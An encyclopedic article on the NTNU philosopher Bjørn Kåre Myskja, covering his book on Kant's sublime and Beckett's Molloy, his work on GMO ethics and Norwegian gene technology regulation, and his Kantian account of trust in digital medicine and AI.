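# Bjørn Kåre Myskja: Kant scholar and ethicist of technology at NTNU Trondheim

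## Kant's aesthetics and the book on Beckett, to 2003

Bjørn Kåre Myskja is professor of ethics and political philosophy at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. His NTNU staff page, *Bjørn K. Myskja*, lists his fields as bioethics, the ethics of technology, Kantian and Aristotelian ethics, political philosophy and aesthetics. He was an associate professor there by 2002, according to a publisher's note on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive. That year he published a book on Immanuel Kant's theory of the sublime and Samuel Beckett's novel *Molloy*. Most of his writing since then concerns biotechnology, food and medicine, and much of it draws on Kant. In 2007 he was one of three NTNU editors of *Etikk i praksis*, a Nordic journal of applied ethics, according to its contributors' page, *Om bidragsyterne i dette nummeret*. He also advised Roe Fremstedal's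 doctorate on Kierkegaard and Kant (2006–10), according to Fremstedal's CV at NTNU.

Myskja was already working on applied ethics while he was finishing the book on Beckett. In February 2000 he and Jon Lamvik gave a talk on teaching ethics to first-year medical students, and in 2001 he lectured to Norwegian doctors on the treatment of seriously ill children.

### Kant's moral philosophy

Kant (1724–1804) thought that morality rests on one supreme principle, which he called the categorical imperative. Ordinary advice, such as "save money if you want to retire early", binds only people who have that aim, whereas a categorical imperative binds people whatever they want. Kant states the principle in several ways in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). One is that you should act only on a maxim (roughly, the personal policy behind an action) that you could also will as a law for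 everyone. Kant's example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, so the policy would no longer work.

Another version, the formula of humanity, requires us to treat people, ourselves included, never merely as means but always also as ends. The borrower fails here too, because he steers the lender towards a goal that the lender does not know about and could not agree to. The word "merely" matters because we use bakers and bus drivers as means every day, and Kant does not object as long as we also respect them as people with purposes of their own.

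Both versions rest on autonomy, which for Kant means self-legislation. A person who acts from appetite, from fear of punishment or merely because a church commands it follows a law that comes from elsewhere. An autonomous person follows a law that their own reason could lay down for everyone. This is more demanding than autonomy in the everyday medical sense, which is often little more than the patient's right to choose.

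In the short essay "What is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant turned the idea into a call to think for oneself. He describes immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and blames people for it when they lack courage rather than intelligence. He remarks how comfortable it is to have a book that understands for us, a pastor who has a conscience for us and a doctor who decides our diet. Yet he does not tell people to defy every authority. An officer on duty must carry out orders, but may criticise them in print afterwards. In his later work on trust, Myskja asks how much a competent adult may leave to experts.

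### The sublime

Kant's theory of the sublime appears in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), alongside his theory of beauty. Saying that I like herring only reports my own taste, but if I call a flower beautiful, I expect you to agree, although I can't prove that it is beautiful. Kant explains this expectation by a harmony between imagination and understanding, faculties that we all share. The flower seems arranged to suit our minds, though we assign it no actual purpose. Kant calls this the form of purposiveness, and Myskja's paper "Form of Purposiveness" was written for the proceedings of the Ninth International Kant Congress (2001).

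With the sublime, the object does not suit us at all. Kant divides the experience into two kinds.

The mathematical sublime concerns size. Kant distinguishes measuring by numbers from judging size by eye. Numbers go on forever, but a person can take in only so much at one look. Someone who stands too close to an Egyptian pyramid loses hold of the lowest stones before seeing the top. Failing to take in the whole, as reason requires, is unpleasant. The pleasure comes from noticing that the standard we fail to meet is set by our own reason, which lets us think of a totality, even infinity, that the senses cannot present.

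The dynamical sublime concerns power. Kant's examples include volcanoes, hurricanes and a raging ocean. We have to watch them from somewhere safe, because a terrified person would run away and could not judge them sublime. We see that nature could crush us, but we also become aware that we could stand by our principles even if it threatened our property, health or lives.

Clewis (2023), in *Can Painting Evoke the Kantian Sublime?*, says that the mathematical sublime gives a feeling of reason's theoretical powers and the dynamical sublime a feeling of its practical ones. In both cases, Kant reserves the word "sublime" for the state of mind that an object such as a mountain or a storm brings about, so strictly speaking we are wrong to call the object itself sublime, as we tend to do.

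### From the sublime to *Molloy*

Myskja (2002), in *The Sublime in Kant and Beckett*, starts from Beckett's novel *Molloy*, published in French in 1951. In its first half, a crippled vagrant tells of a journey to find his mother. In the second, an agent named Moran sets out to find Molloy, deteriorates on the way, and ends his account by contradicting its opening sentences. Both men commit acts of brutal violence for no good reason. *Molloy* is hard to defend as moral education on the usual grounds that novels offer characters to admire or widen our sympathies. Myskja holds that Beckett's display of meaninglessness nevertheless produces a feeling of the sublime in the reader, and he asks whether that feeling could have moral value.

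Myskja first interprets the sublime in light of both Kant's aesthetics and his ethics, and proposes an account of how a judgement based on feeling can claim to hold for everyone. Kant thinks we may expect others to share our sense of the sublime because we may presume they have a capacity for moral feeling.

In the *Critique* Kant says that beauty prepares us to love something without self-interest, and the sublime to esteem something even against our interest. The feeling of the sublime resembles respect for the moral law, which also humbles us and lifts us up, but this resemblance doesn't establish a connection between them. Being thrilled by a volcano doesn't imply that someone will keep a promise next week, and for Kant an action has moral worth only when it comes from duty, so no uplifting emotion can replace duty as the motive. Myskja concludes that Kant claims the sublime serves morality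 but never explains how. The book's main addition to Kant is therefore a theory of how judgements of the sublime can help to cultivate moral character, which Myskja develops through Kant's views on culture, on maxims and the disposition beneath them, and on moral conversion.

Any theory of this kind runs into two difficulties in Kant. One is that it may be circular. Kant says that a person who has not developed some moral ideas will find the Alps merely frightening, so the experience seems to require what it is supposed to cultivate. This problem looks manageable, because exercise also requires the muscles it strengthens, and Kant thinks that everyone has at least the predisposition to moral ideas.

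The other, worse difficulty comes from Kant's account of moral change. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he holds that becoming good takes a revolution in one's disposition, in which a person stops putting self-love above the moral law. Gradual reform of conduct accompanies this revolution. Kant also places the free self, which makes this choice, outside time, so it is hard to see how reading a novel, or any other event in time, could bring the choice about. The sublime could more plausibly support somebody who has already made the choice, by making reason's independence vivid. Myskja's conclusion that *Molloy* can serve the reader's moral cultivation is compatible with this weaker role, since it does not require the novel to make anyone good.

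The remaining steps are that Kant allows art, including narrative art, to be sublime, and that *Molloy* is an example. The case for *Molloy* might rest on episodes like the one in which Molloy spends pages working out, meticulously and to no purpose, how to suck sixteen stones in strict rotation while keeping them in four pockets. A reader who keeps trying to gather such episodes into a story with a point keeps failing, somewhat as the eye fails to take in the pyramid, and may become aware of the demand for sense that the book does not meet. The benefit would then come from the reader's own response and not from any lesson in the text, so amoral content need not spoil it. However, the account needs a way to tell a sublime failure of meaning from an ordinary one, because many books make no sense and only irritate the reader.

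### Can art be sublime for Kant?

This is the most disputed step. Kant names the pyramids and St Peter's in Rome as things that arouse the feeling of the sublime, but he then adds that a pure example must not come from art, because thoughts about what the thing is for get mixed into the judgement. Yet he opens the discussion by saying that he will consider "first only" the sublime in nature, which suggests that a treatment of art will follow, though none does. Later he allows that a verse tragedy, a didactic poem or an oratorio can unite the sublime with beauty.

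In *Lyotard and Kant on the State of the Sublime in Art*, Kvokačka takes these passages to show that Kant left room for sublime art. Kvokačka argues that if true sublimity lies in the mind of the person judging, it should not matter whether a cliff or a cathedral starts the process.

Abaci (2023), in *Kant and the Possibility of the Sublime in the Visual Arts*, thinks it makes a large difference. The feeling of the sublime reveals our freedom from nature, so nature has to be part of the experience. Art also aims to please, and Kant expects it to represent even ugly things beautifully, so our response to a painted storm would be a response to the beauty of the painting. *A Principled Account of Artistic Sublimity in Kant's Critique of Judgment* describes a position of this sort, on which art can depict the sublime but not evoke it.

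Abaci also argues against the most popular solution to the problem, which relies on what Kant calls aesthetic ideas. These are products of an artist's imagination that prompt more thought than any concept can capture. Several scholars have used them to explain how art can be sublime. Abaci replies that for Kant all beautiful art expresses aesthetic ideas, so this account would implausibly make all beautiful art sublime. Besides, the imagination fails in the sublime, whereas in aesthetic ideas it succeeds and the understanding cannot keep up.

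Myskja's chapter on art also discusses genius and aesthetic ideas before turning to the sublime, so this objection applies to him to the extent that his case rests on them. The objection is strong against the general thesis but seems weaker against *Molloy*. Kvokačka maintains that the variety in an aesthetic idea overwhelms the imagination as soon as it tries to grasp the whole. That is doubtful for a graceful sonnet, but it is a fair description of reading Beckett. A defender of Myskja could restrict the claim to works that overwhelm the imagination in this way and so avoid making all art sublime.

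Abaci allows art a limited connection to the sublime. A viewer may see a work as sheer size or power, forgetting that somebody made it and what it represents, or a work may portray another person's experience of the sublime. Neither option helps much with *Molloy*, because reading a novel requires attention to what its words represent, and Beckett's narrators hardly emerge from their defeats with a sense of reason's superiority.

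Other scholars are more open to the idea of sublime literature. Clewis argues that Kant is not committed to denying sublime art, and treats poetry and architecture as easier cases than painting. Clewis answers the worry that nobody can feel beauty and sublimity at once by saying that we can classify a work among the beautiful arts without feeling its beauty, which fits *Molloy* rather well. In *The Poetic Possibility of the Sublime*, Guyer (2015) notes that Kant ranks poetry highly, as the art that makes the fullest use of the dimensions of communication. Clewis reports Guyer's later observation that Kant used the same poetic example, a description of the kingdom of hell, in an essay of 1764 and again in 1790. Kvokačka lists earlier work by both Guyer and Abaci on the sceptical side, but each has since moved some way towards the view that Myskja defended in 2002.

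So Myskja has fairly good grounds for saying that Kant does not rule out sublime art. The claim that Kant's view extends to novels is more of a reconstruction. Where Kant mentions novels in this part of the *Critique*, he complains that they make the heart limp and insensitive to duty, though he has sentimental novels in mind, and Beckett's are not sentimental.

A different challenge comes from readers who accept that modern art is sublime but reject Kant's view that the conflict in sublime experience is resolved. The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard took avant-garde art to be sublime because, as Kvokačka explains, its conflict never resolves. Slade (2007), in *Lyotard, Beckett, Duras, and the Postmodern Sublime*, applies Lyotard's ideas to Beckett, whose characters lose track of their place, their time and their names. If the conflict never resolves for readers of *Molloy*, Myskja's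 moral conclusion is doubtful, because on Kant's account the benefit depends on displeasure giving way to an awareness of reason. Whether this happens is partly a question about readers, which interpreting Kant cannot settle.

PhilArchive lists eight citations of the book, as many as for Myskja's 2006 article on genetically modified plants. Scholars still write about Kant and Beckett together, as Rolando Pérez did in *Studia Philosophica Kantiana* (2025), where he also discussed Borges.

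### Other work on art and on Kant

Myskja soon tried the theory on other works. According to NTNU's list of his lectures, he spoke in Trondheim in October 2003 on the mathematical sublime in *The Passing*, a video by the American artist Bill Viola, and later that month on "sublime violence" in Franz Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony", where a machine writes a condemned man's sentence into his body. He occasionally returned to art, for instance in a 2009 talk at the Falstad Centre, a memorial on the site of a Nazi prison camp, on violence and the ambiguous morality of art. With Siri Granum Carson and Jonathan Knowles, he edited *Kant: Here, Now, and How* (2011), essays in honour of the NTNU philosopher Truls Wyller.

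Myskja also worked on the subject of the second half of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, purposes in living things. In 2003 he published a Norwegian article on teleological judgements in biology and autopoiesis, the idea that an organism continually produces its own parts. In March of that year he gave a Kantian account of the moral status of plants at a congress on agricultural and food ethics in Toulouse, where he also presented a poster with four colleagues on a genetically modified strawberry.

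## Gene technology, lay opinion and public advice, 2003 to 2020

The genetically modified strawberry came from an EU-funded project that combined biology, sociology and ethics. The biologists wanted a plant that resists grey mould, a fungus that growers otherwise control with fungicides. The fungus enters the plant's cells by breaking down their walls with an enzyme, and strawberries already have genes for a protein that inhibits this enzyme. The team combined two of these genes with different strawberry promoters (DNA that controls how strongly a gene is expressed) so that the plant would make more of the protein. They also removed the antibiotic resistance gene they had used as a marker, which left only strawberry DNA.

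A transgenic plant, by contrast, carries genes from another species. Myskja (2006) calls plants like the strawberry intragenic, and in *The Moral Difference between Intragenic and Transgenic Modification of Plants* he asks whether the difference matters morally or is just a way to sell a controversial product. In a survey by Reidun Heggem of the Norwegian Centre for Rural Research, 75% of respondents agreed at least partly that moving genes within a species is more acceptable than moving them between species, and 10% disagreed. Someone who rejects both could also have agreed, so the figure doesn't show that people would welcome the strawberry.

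Myskja takes people who complain that crossing species borders is unnatural to be objecting to hubris, the belief that we control more than we do. People use "crossing species borders", "playing God" and "meddling with nature" interchangeably. He accepts that biologists define "species" in several ways, that species evolve, and that being unnatural does not make something bad, but he thinks these objections miss the point of the complaint.

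He gives three reasons for treating intragenic and transgenic plants differently. The first is that we should respect lay opinion. Myskja objects to the reply, which many scientists would give, that the public is ignorant and needs educating. He argues that this reply treats the scientific view as complete, although science works by assuming that it may be wrong. He adds that scientists are a fairly uniform group, and that discussion tends to make like-minded groups more extreme. He concludes that we have a duty to put the lay argument in its best form and test it. This establishes only that lay opinion deserves a proper hearing, after which it may still be rejected.

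The second reason is that intragenic plants involve less uncertainty. Some critics say that recombining DNA is equally unpredictable wherever the DNA comes from, and Myskja concedes that the new sequence is inserted at an unknown place in the genome either way. But the strawberry has always made this protein, so we know roughly what it does in the plant's usual surroundings.

Myskja gives most weight to the third reason, respect for what he calls the "otherness" of nature. Evolution usually changes species slowly and locally, which gives other organisms time to adjust. Modern agriculture introduces radically new traits in many places at once, into ecosystems whose reactions nobody can predict in detail. Myskja recognizes that this objection could rule out all biotechnology, and perhaps all modern farming. He avoids that conclusion by defining intragenic modification as modification that yields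 a plant that traditional breeding could also have produced.

The definition saves the argument but also weakens it. Myskja himself says that the novelty of the trait now matters more than the origin of the gene, so the species border is only a rough guide. It is also unclear whether the strawberry meets the definition. The level of the protein varies over the season in ordinary strawberries, while the modified plant makes a lot of it all the time, and Myskja doesn't show that a breeder could have achieved that.

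*The case for regulating intragenic GMOs* (2008) responds to Myskja and to K. Nielsen, the biologist who proposed the term "intragenic", and treats both as believing that intragenic plants are more natural and therefore less risky. It argues against exempting these plants from regulation. Myskja had asked for different rules, not an exemption, so the actual disagreement is over how much safer the plants are.

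### Four kinds of lay expert

If lay people deserve a hearing, what do they know that experts don't? Myskja (2007), in *Lay expertise*, takes up this question for biobanks, collections of human samples for research. He distinguishes four meanings of "lay expert":

- The "educated Rita", named after the film *Educating Rita*, is a lay person whom experts have taught about an issue, for instance at a consensus conference, where a panel of 10 to 14 people questions specialists and writes recommendations.
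- The "autodidact" studies a subject in order to challenge the experts, as disability activists have done in genetics.
- The "sage" has practical knowledge. The sociologist Brian Wynne's example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, who knew their hills better than the scientists who came to manage the fallout from Chernobyl.
- The "clear-sighted" has no special knowledge and can see what training hides, like the child who says that the emperor has no clothes.

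Myskja finds his main reason for involving the public in biobanks in only one kind of layperson, the clear-sighted outsider, who can ask what kind of health service and medical research we want in the first place. An "educated Rita", a layperson taught by experts, tends to learn their outlook along with their facts, and studies of citizens' juries found recommendations very close to expert advice. Scientists judge the autodidact and the sage by how well their contributions fit what science already accepts. Sages, whose knowledge is local, are also rare here because biobanks raise general questions.

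An obvious worry is that this treats ignorance as a strength. In European surveys from 1996 to 2002, about a third of respondents agreed that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. Many people also prefer to leave biobanks to experts, as did donors to the HUNT biobank in Nord-Trøndelag, who trusted the local researchers and felt no need to help govern it. Myskja replies that one scandal can destroy such trust, and that people don't need to know genetics to notice when researchers have lost touch with ordinary life.

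He also distinguishes two grounds for participation. The first is that people affected by a decision have a stake in it and should have a say. Myskja thinks this leads to bargaining, in which the more powerful interests win. He prefers the second, deliberative democracy, in which citizens give each other reasons that free and equal people could accept, and a fair procedure makes the outcome legitimate even for those who disagree with it. He compares this with Kant's view that the form of a rule, not its content, determines whether it is moral.

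Myskja recommends focus groups because the people he most wants to hear from are the least likely to volunteer. In these groups they can talk among equals without fear of looking ignorant. Social scientists then analyse the conversations and bring the results into journals and politics. This gives experts influence again, because someone with training has to decide which remarks were clear-sighted and which were confused. Myskja accepts that lay views need interpreting, but he gives lay people no way to correct the interpretation.

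In 2007 he also helped to start the journal *Etikk i praksis*. In its opening editorial, listed on PhilArchive, he, Rune Nydal and Berge Solberg wrote that they aimed to bring Nordic researchers in applied ethics into closer contact and make the field more visible. The three wrote further editorials on food, crises and nanotechnology. About six years after the launch, they argued in an editorial that the Nordic welfare model creates conditions for ethical debate that most other democracies don't fully share.

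### Precaution and vaccines for farmed fish

By 2011 Myskja had become more sceptical of public participation. In *Precaution or Integrated Responsibility Approach to Nanovaccines in Fish Farming* (2011), Anne Ingeborg Myhr and Myskja examine the precautionary principle, the idea that we should sometimes act against a threat before science has confirmed it. Myhr worked at GenØk, a biosafety centre in Tromsø.

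Under weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Critics find these versions empty, because the evidence they seem to require is enough for an ordinary risk assessment. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology, and tend to leave out the harm done by existing practices.

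A UNESCO expert group proposed a middle way in 2005. It called for action against "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain", after weighing the consequences of action and inaction in a participatory process. The group considered harm unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without regard for the human rights of those affected.

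Myhr and Myskja thought this was the best version so far, and tested it on the case of vaccines carried by nanoparticles of PLGA, a biodegradable polymer. The particles protect the vaccine from enzymes and release it slowly. PLGA already had medical uses at larger sizes, and it breaks down into lactic and glycolic acid, which the body can process. But smaller particles may be more reactive, and Myhr and Myskja knew of no study on the effects of eating fish vaccinated with them.

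They find that the principle gives little guidance on such a case. Scientists from different fields disagree about which dangers are plausible, and "harm" is no easier to define. When farmed salmon escape and breed with wild salmon, some people see a serious loss and others see a somewhat different salmon. The UNESCO group expected people to agree more readily about particular cases than about ethical theories. Here the reverse seems true, since nearly everyone agrees that irreversible damage is wrong but people disagree about what counts as damage.

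Myhr and Myskja also doubt that "equity" is the right word for what we owe future generations, because we can't share fairly with people whose number and interests we don't know. They turn instead to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that our technological power makes us responsible for keeping human life on earth possible. For Jonas, this responsibility includes a duty to gain knowledge, and so to accept some uncertainty. Too much caution could also hurt future people, for instance by holding back a vaccine that would make food production more stable.

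Myhr and Myskja want a broad group of experts, including ecologists, sociologists and ethicists, to assess each application and report their disagreements openly. They would give expert arguments more weight than public ones and involve lay people mainly to widen the experts' view. In 2006, Myskja had wanted lay arguments heard "on an equal footing" with expert opinion wherever stakes and uncertainty are high. His position changed mainly because many people decline the role. That seems a good reason not to press them into meetings, but a weaker one for giving less weight to what they think. The appeal to responsibility also leaves open what counts as harm, and Myhr and Myskja admit that their approach does not avoid the problem of vagueness.

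### The Gene Technology Act

Norwegian law requires the authorities to make such judgements. Norway follows the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) through the European Economic Area agreement but may add its own criteria, as *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries* explains. The Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires the production and use of GMOs to be safe, ethically justifiable and socially acceptable. The authorities must also give "considerable weight" to whether releasing an organism will benefit society and promote sustainable development. Myskja and Myhr (2020), in *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms*, describe how these requirements have worked and argue for keeping them.

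The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, an independent body appointed by the government, carries out these non-safety assessments. It considers, for instance, whether farmers can reuse seed, how herbicide use would change and who in Norway would benefit. It has sent lists of questions to applicants, but most of these companies never replied. Norway is a small market, and answering might concede that the questions are legitimate. Norway has approved five carnations modified for colour, and the only company to reply made some of them. It mentioned new colours, jobs and better wages. The Board was unimpressed, since any successful flower would create jobs, but a majority still recommended approval because a ban seemed excessive for something so minor.

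Norway has banned ten GM plants, mostly because of risks to health or the environment, such as the spread of antibiotic resistance genes. In 2017 it banned maize 1507 on ethical grounds. The plant tolerates glufosinate-ammonium, a herbicide that Norwegian farmers may not use because it is toxic, and the Board thought it a double standard to let people elsewhere take a risk that Norway refuses. Yet Norway imports many other crops grown with pesticides it bans at home. Myskja and Myhr reply that the maize, unlike those crops, is designed for use with the banned herbicide. This difference doesn't matter to a farm worker exposed to a pesticide, so the charge of inconsistency still has some force.

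People disagree about whether the requirement should extend to genome editing, the targeted change of an organism's DNA with tools such as CRISPR. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that edited organisms are GMOs. Opponents point out that some are indistinguishable from plants that breeders produce by using chemicals to cause mutations (mutagenesis), which EU law exempts.

Myskja and Myhr think this similarity is relevant to safety but doesn't settle the social questions. Developers can patent edited organisms, which shifts control over food from farmers and public institutions to companies, and people can't do without food. Norway also has a long tradition of public and cooperative control over farming and breeding. They add that if the technology is powerful and new enough to deserve patents, its developers can't also treat its products as ordinary. This is their best argument,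 though it doesn't apply to unpatented edited plants. They want those assessed too, and for this they rely on the Norwegian tradition, which they concede doesn't by itself justify the same rules worldwide.

The main objection is that non-safety criteria are vague and subjective, which could lead to arbitrary refusals. Herbicide-tolerant soy, for example, might look unsustainable at first but much more sustainable once data show that farmers plough less. Some values are also hard to compare, as when wiping out a mosquito species could save many people from malaria. Myskja and Myhr answer that risk assessment also involves value judgements, that traffic rules already trade lives against freedom of movement, and that decisions become more predictable as cases accumulate.

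A second objection is that heavy regulation delays useful products. They reply that these assessments are cheap, because they consist mainly of argument from existing information and can run alongside the risk assessment. Their reply addresses the cost of doing the assessment but not the risk of failing it, which a company also has to consider before it invests.

### The Board's proposal and other advisory work

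Myskja was a member of the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board when it published *A forward-looking regulatory framework for GMO* (2018). He and ten of the other thirteen voting members wanted to sort organisms into tiers according to the genetic change. Sigrid Bratlie, one of the Board's advisers, set out the proposal in *EMBO Reports* (2019) with Myskja, the Board's leader Kristin Halvorsen and three others.

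*Exclusion or exemption from risk regulation* summarises their system. Temporary changes that an organism can't pass on would fall outside the law. The first tier would cover changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. Developers would notify the authorities and confirm that the organism qualifies. The second tier, an expedited approval, would generally cover plants with added genes from their own species. Organisms with genes from across the species barrier, or with artificial DNA, would need full authorisation. Myskja's 2006 distinction reappears here as a boundary between tiers. All GMOs would still be assessed for benefit, sustainability and ethics.

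The Board split over how demanding that assessment should be. Myskja was among seven members who wanted to give considerable weight to a positive contribution to society and sustainability, as a way of steering technology. Six others thought the absence of negative effects was enough for the lower tiers. He also joined a minority of five who wanted to regulate some conventional methods, including mutagenesis, like equivalent GMOs, on grounds of equal treatment. This vote to change the law fits awkwardly with the 2020 article, which defends assessing edited organisms without requiring the same of conventional ones, though the article is about what to do under existing law.

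The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board's public consultation drew 50 responses. The Board reports that many respondents from industry and research supported tiered regulation, while many farmers' and environmental organisations feared that a notification or a quick assessment would miss risks. Some scientists wanted to regulate plants purely by their traits, as Canada does.

All the members asked the government to appoint a committee on the law. The government appointed Genteknologiutvalget in November 2020, and the committee delivered its report, *Genteknologi i en bærekraftig fremtid*, in June 2023. *Global regulatory policies for animal biotechnology* nevertheless described Norway as unlikely to adopt the tiers before the EU had settled its own rules.

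In 2019 Myskja, Ellen-Marie Forsberg, Bjørn Hofmann, Matthias Kaiser, Roger Strand and Lars Ursin wrote a guide to applying the Act's ethics criterion. The Norwegian Environment Agency had commissioned the guide. According to NTNU, Myskja sat on the advisory board of a German project on risk and technology assessment for GMOs in 2020 and 2021. The project was funded by the Bundesamt für Naturschutz, Germany's federal nature conservation agency.

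### Conscientious objection

Myskja also served on the 2016 government committee on freedom of conscience at work. Two years later, he and Morten Magelssen published "Conscientious objection to intentional killing" in *BMC Medical Ethics*. They ask whether health professionals should have a right to refuse tasks that conflict with their conscience, as some do with abortion or euthanasia.

Defenders of such a right usually appeal to moral integrity, arguing that forcing people to do what they believe is seriously wrong damages them as moral agents. Opponents reply that this supports at most a "moral courtesy", which an employer may extend but doesn't owe. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Myskja and Magelssen draw on political philosophy to argue for a legal right to accommodation.

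As the title indicates, they present this as an argument for toleration. Tolerating a refusal doesn't mean agreeing with it, so a state could grant the right without deciding whether the objectors are correct about abortion. Restricting the right to cases of intentional killing also keeps it from covering every scruple an employee might have. This limit is hard to apply because people who disagree about abortion often disagree about whether it is killing in the relevant sense. A right to refuse can also burden patients, especially where few other doctors are available.

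Myskja and Magelssen also worked with Astrid Haaland Barlaup and two others on a 2019 article about public attitudes to conscientious objection, a subject few researchers had studied. They expected these attitudes to influence political decisions and people's trust in health care.

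## A Kantian theory of trust in technology, 2004 to 2024

Myskja's interest in trust dates at least to his work on biobanks. He wrote about consent to biobank research in 2004 and, three years later, about the HUNT donors' trust in their local researchers. Over the next two decades he used Kant to work out when such trust is acceptable. In *Public Trust in Technology*, Myskja (2024) admits that Kant wrote little about trust and even less about trust in institutions. But he follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who considers trust central to Kant's ethics because the categorical imperative rules out deception and coercion.

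### Trust on the internet

In *The categorical imperative and the ethics of trust* (2008), Myskja asks whether people can trust each other online, where they don't meet in person. The Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup held that trust is the normal human condition, and that our prejudices about strangers usually break down in their presence. Emmanuel Levinas based responsibility on the experience of another person's face. Myskja answers the worry that online trust is therefore inferior by arguing that both philosophers also put conversation at the centre of the encounter, and people can converse online. He cites evidence that trust may take longer to build online but can lead to relationships as valuable or harmful as those formed in person.

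He also argues that, besides the duty to be trustworthy, we have a duty to trust others, which he derives from both versions of the categorical imperative. Nobody could will a world of general mistrust, because children depend on others and could never become autonomous adults in it. Mistrusting people is also disrespectful, because it treats them as if they don't follow the moral law.

The first argument does not fully support his conclusion. A policy of trusting family and being wary of strangers would pass Kant's test, since children could still grow up under it. The argument from respect is better, but one can withhold trust from a stranger without judging them dishonest, as Myskja pointed out in 2024.

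Kant was also rather pessimistic about people. He advised limiting trust even between the best of friends, and he observed that civilised people pretend to be better than they are. He thought this pretence could do some good, because people who keep up an appearance of virtue may eventually acquire some virtue. Myskja sees something similar online, where people have more control over how they present themselves. Each side knows that the other is leaving things out, which may make it easier to talk openly about what matters to them.

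Myskja draws on Kant's political philosophy for a different answer to fraud and abuse. Kant thought laws should protect everyone's outward freedom. Myskja adds that they also let people act morally without losing everything to those who don't. An internet without laws or security measures would be a "virtual state of nature" where people would suffer for trusting others. Regulation therefore makes online trust possible, although security is not the same as trust. The article deals only with trust between people, and Myskja leaves open whether we can trust technical systems or only rely on them.

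He turned to technology itself in NANOTRUST, a project on trust in nanotechnology. The Research Council of Norway describes what appears to be the same project, with fish vaccines carried by nanoparticles as its case. Its premise was that independent research needs public faith in scientists' ability to handle uncertainty. In return, scientists would have to understand the limits of their knowledge and accept the public's values and expectations. *Trustworthy Nanotechnology* (Myskja 2011) cites Kant's essay on enlightenment, which later became the main text for Myskja's theory.

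The same year, his chapter "Trust, Lies and Virtuality" appeared in *Trust and Virtual Worlds* (2011), a volume edited by Ess and Thorseth on how trust can grow online when people have historically built it face to face. A textbook chapter followed in 2023.

### Digital medicine

Myskja and Kristin Solum Steinsbekk apply the theory to health care in *Personalized medicine, digital technology and trust* (2020). Steinsbekk works in biomedical laboratory science at NTNU and had earlier written with Myskja and Berge Solberg about consent to biobank research.

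Personalised medicine fits prevention, diagnosis and treatment to the individual, using genome sequencing, wearable sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) that finds patterns in the data. Its advocates promise that patients will have more control and rely less on experts for information about their own health. Myskja and Steinsbekk find the reality "murkier". Genomic data are scattered across journals and databases, without a common standard for interpretation. Interpreting them requires doctors, bioinformaticians, database curators and algorithms written by others. A patient may trust her doctor, but neither the doctor nor anyone else controls this system. So patients depend on experts more than before and also have more decisions to make about which ones to trust.

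Myskja and Steinsbekk include AI among the "non-human experts" that patients must decide whether to trust, but they say it may not be an expert in the same sense as a human. It may still replace human experts in many cases. They think this reduces human error and makes results more reliable, but it also partly hides how the system reached a result and makes it less clear who is responsible for it. They describe the technologies as non-accountable and only partly under human control.

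In interviews that Eric Juengst and colleagues published in 2016, some people in the field responded to this complexity by suggesting that professionals should coach patients and withhold information the professionals consider unnecessary. Myskja and Steinsbekk reject this as a mild return to paternalism. They doubt that doctors are morally or legally permitted to withhold information a patient wants. They also expect that the public will learn more about genetics and that better tools will make the information easier to use, but their moral argument doesn't depend on this prediction.

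Paternalism would also encourage what Myskja and Steinsbekk call lazy trust, in which a competent adult leaves judgement to an authority when he or she could and should reflect. In Kant's essay, people who let a doctor decide their diet show this kind of trust. Blind trust, which people place without knowing whether it is deserved, is different because they may have no alternative, as when someone in great pain can reach only one doctor. Myskja and Steinsbekk want patients to place reflexive trust instead, which means considering whether the doctor or system deserves trust and then taking responsibility for placing it.

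This is a lot to ask of people who are ill, and Myskja and Steinsbekk accept that many patients will be unable to make such decisions or will prefer not to. They distinguish a patient who asks the doctor to decide from one whose doctor decides unasked, since the first has made a choice, but they say that the first patient still fails in a duty. They also recognise that personalised medicine pushes responsibility onto people who never sought it, although "forced autonomy is no autonomy". They respond with Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". If patients have a duty to trust reflexively, the authorities must make that possible.

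For this, patients first need institutionalised distrust, an organised search for faults. The idea comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. An airline passenger doesn't know the details of the plane's inspection, but she knows that somebody has systematically looked for defects. Myskja and Steinsbekk call her trust reflexive because she has a reason for it.

When our own health is at stake, they think we also need a person to turn to. This medical expert would explain and discuss the advice, direct the patient to specialists if she wants to know more, and be accountable for giving correct information and sound advice. The expert has to be human because trustworthiness requires accountability, and they hold that only a human being capable of autonomy can merit reflexive trust. They compare the expert to a friend in Kant's sense, who shares in the other's well-being out of good will.

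It is hard to see how a doctor can answer for the output of a system that she doesn't control and may not understand. She might give the patient someone to blame but no better reason to believe the result. A more limited responsibility seems workable. The doctor would answer for whether the test suits the patient and whether the system has passed independent checks, and the hospital or manufacturer would answer for the rest. Myskja and Steinsbekk don't say where the doctor's responsibility should end.

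### Can anyone trust AI?

Some philosophers deny that trust in AI is possible. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, criticises a European Commission expert group for proposing that we build a relationship of trust with AI. One account of trust requires the trusted party to have emotions, and another requires that we can hold it responsible. AI meets neither requirement. It does satisfy a "rational" account, but Ryan argues that this account describes a form of reliance rather than trust.

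Myskja and Steinsbekk agree with much of this, since they reserve reflexive trust for accountable humans, but they still speak of trusting the wider system of experts and technologies. This difference may not matter much in practice. A patient could rely on a program that reads her scans, and trust the hospital that chose it and the doctor who explains the result.

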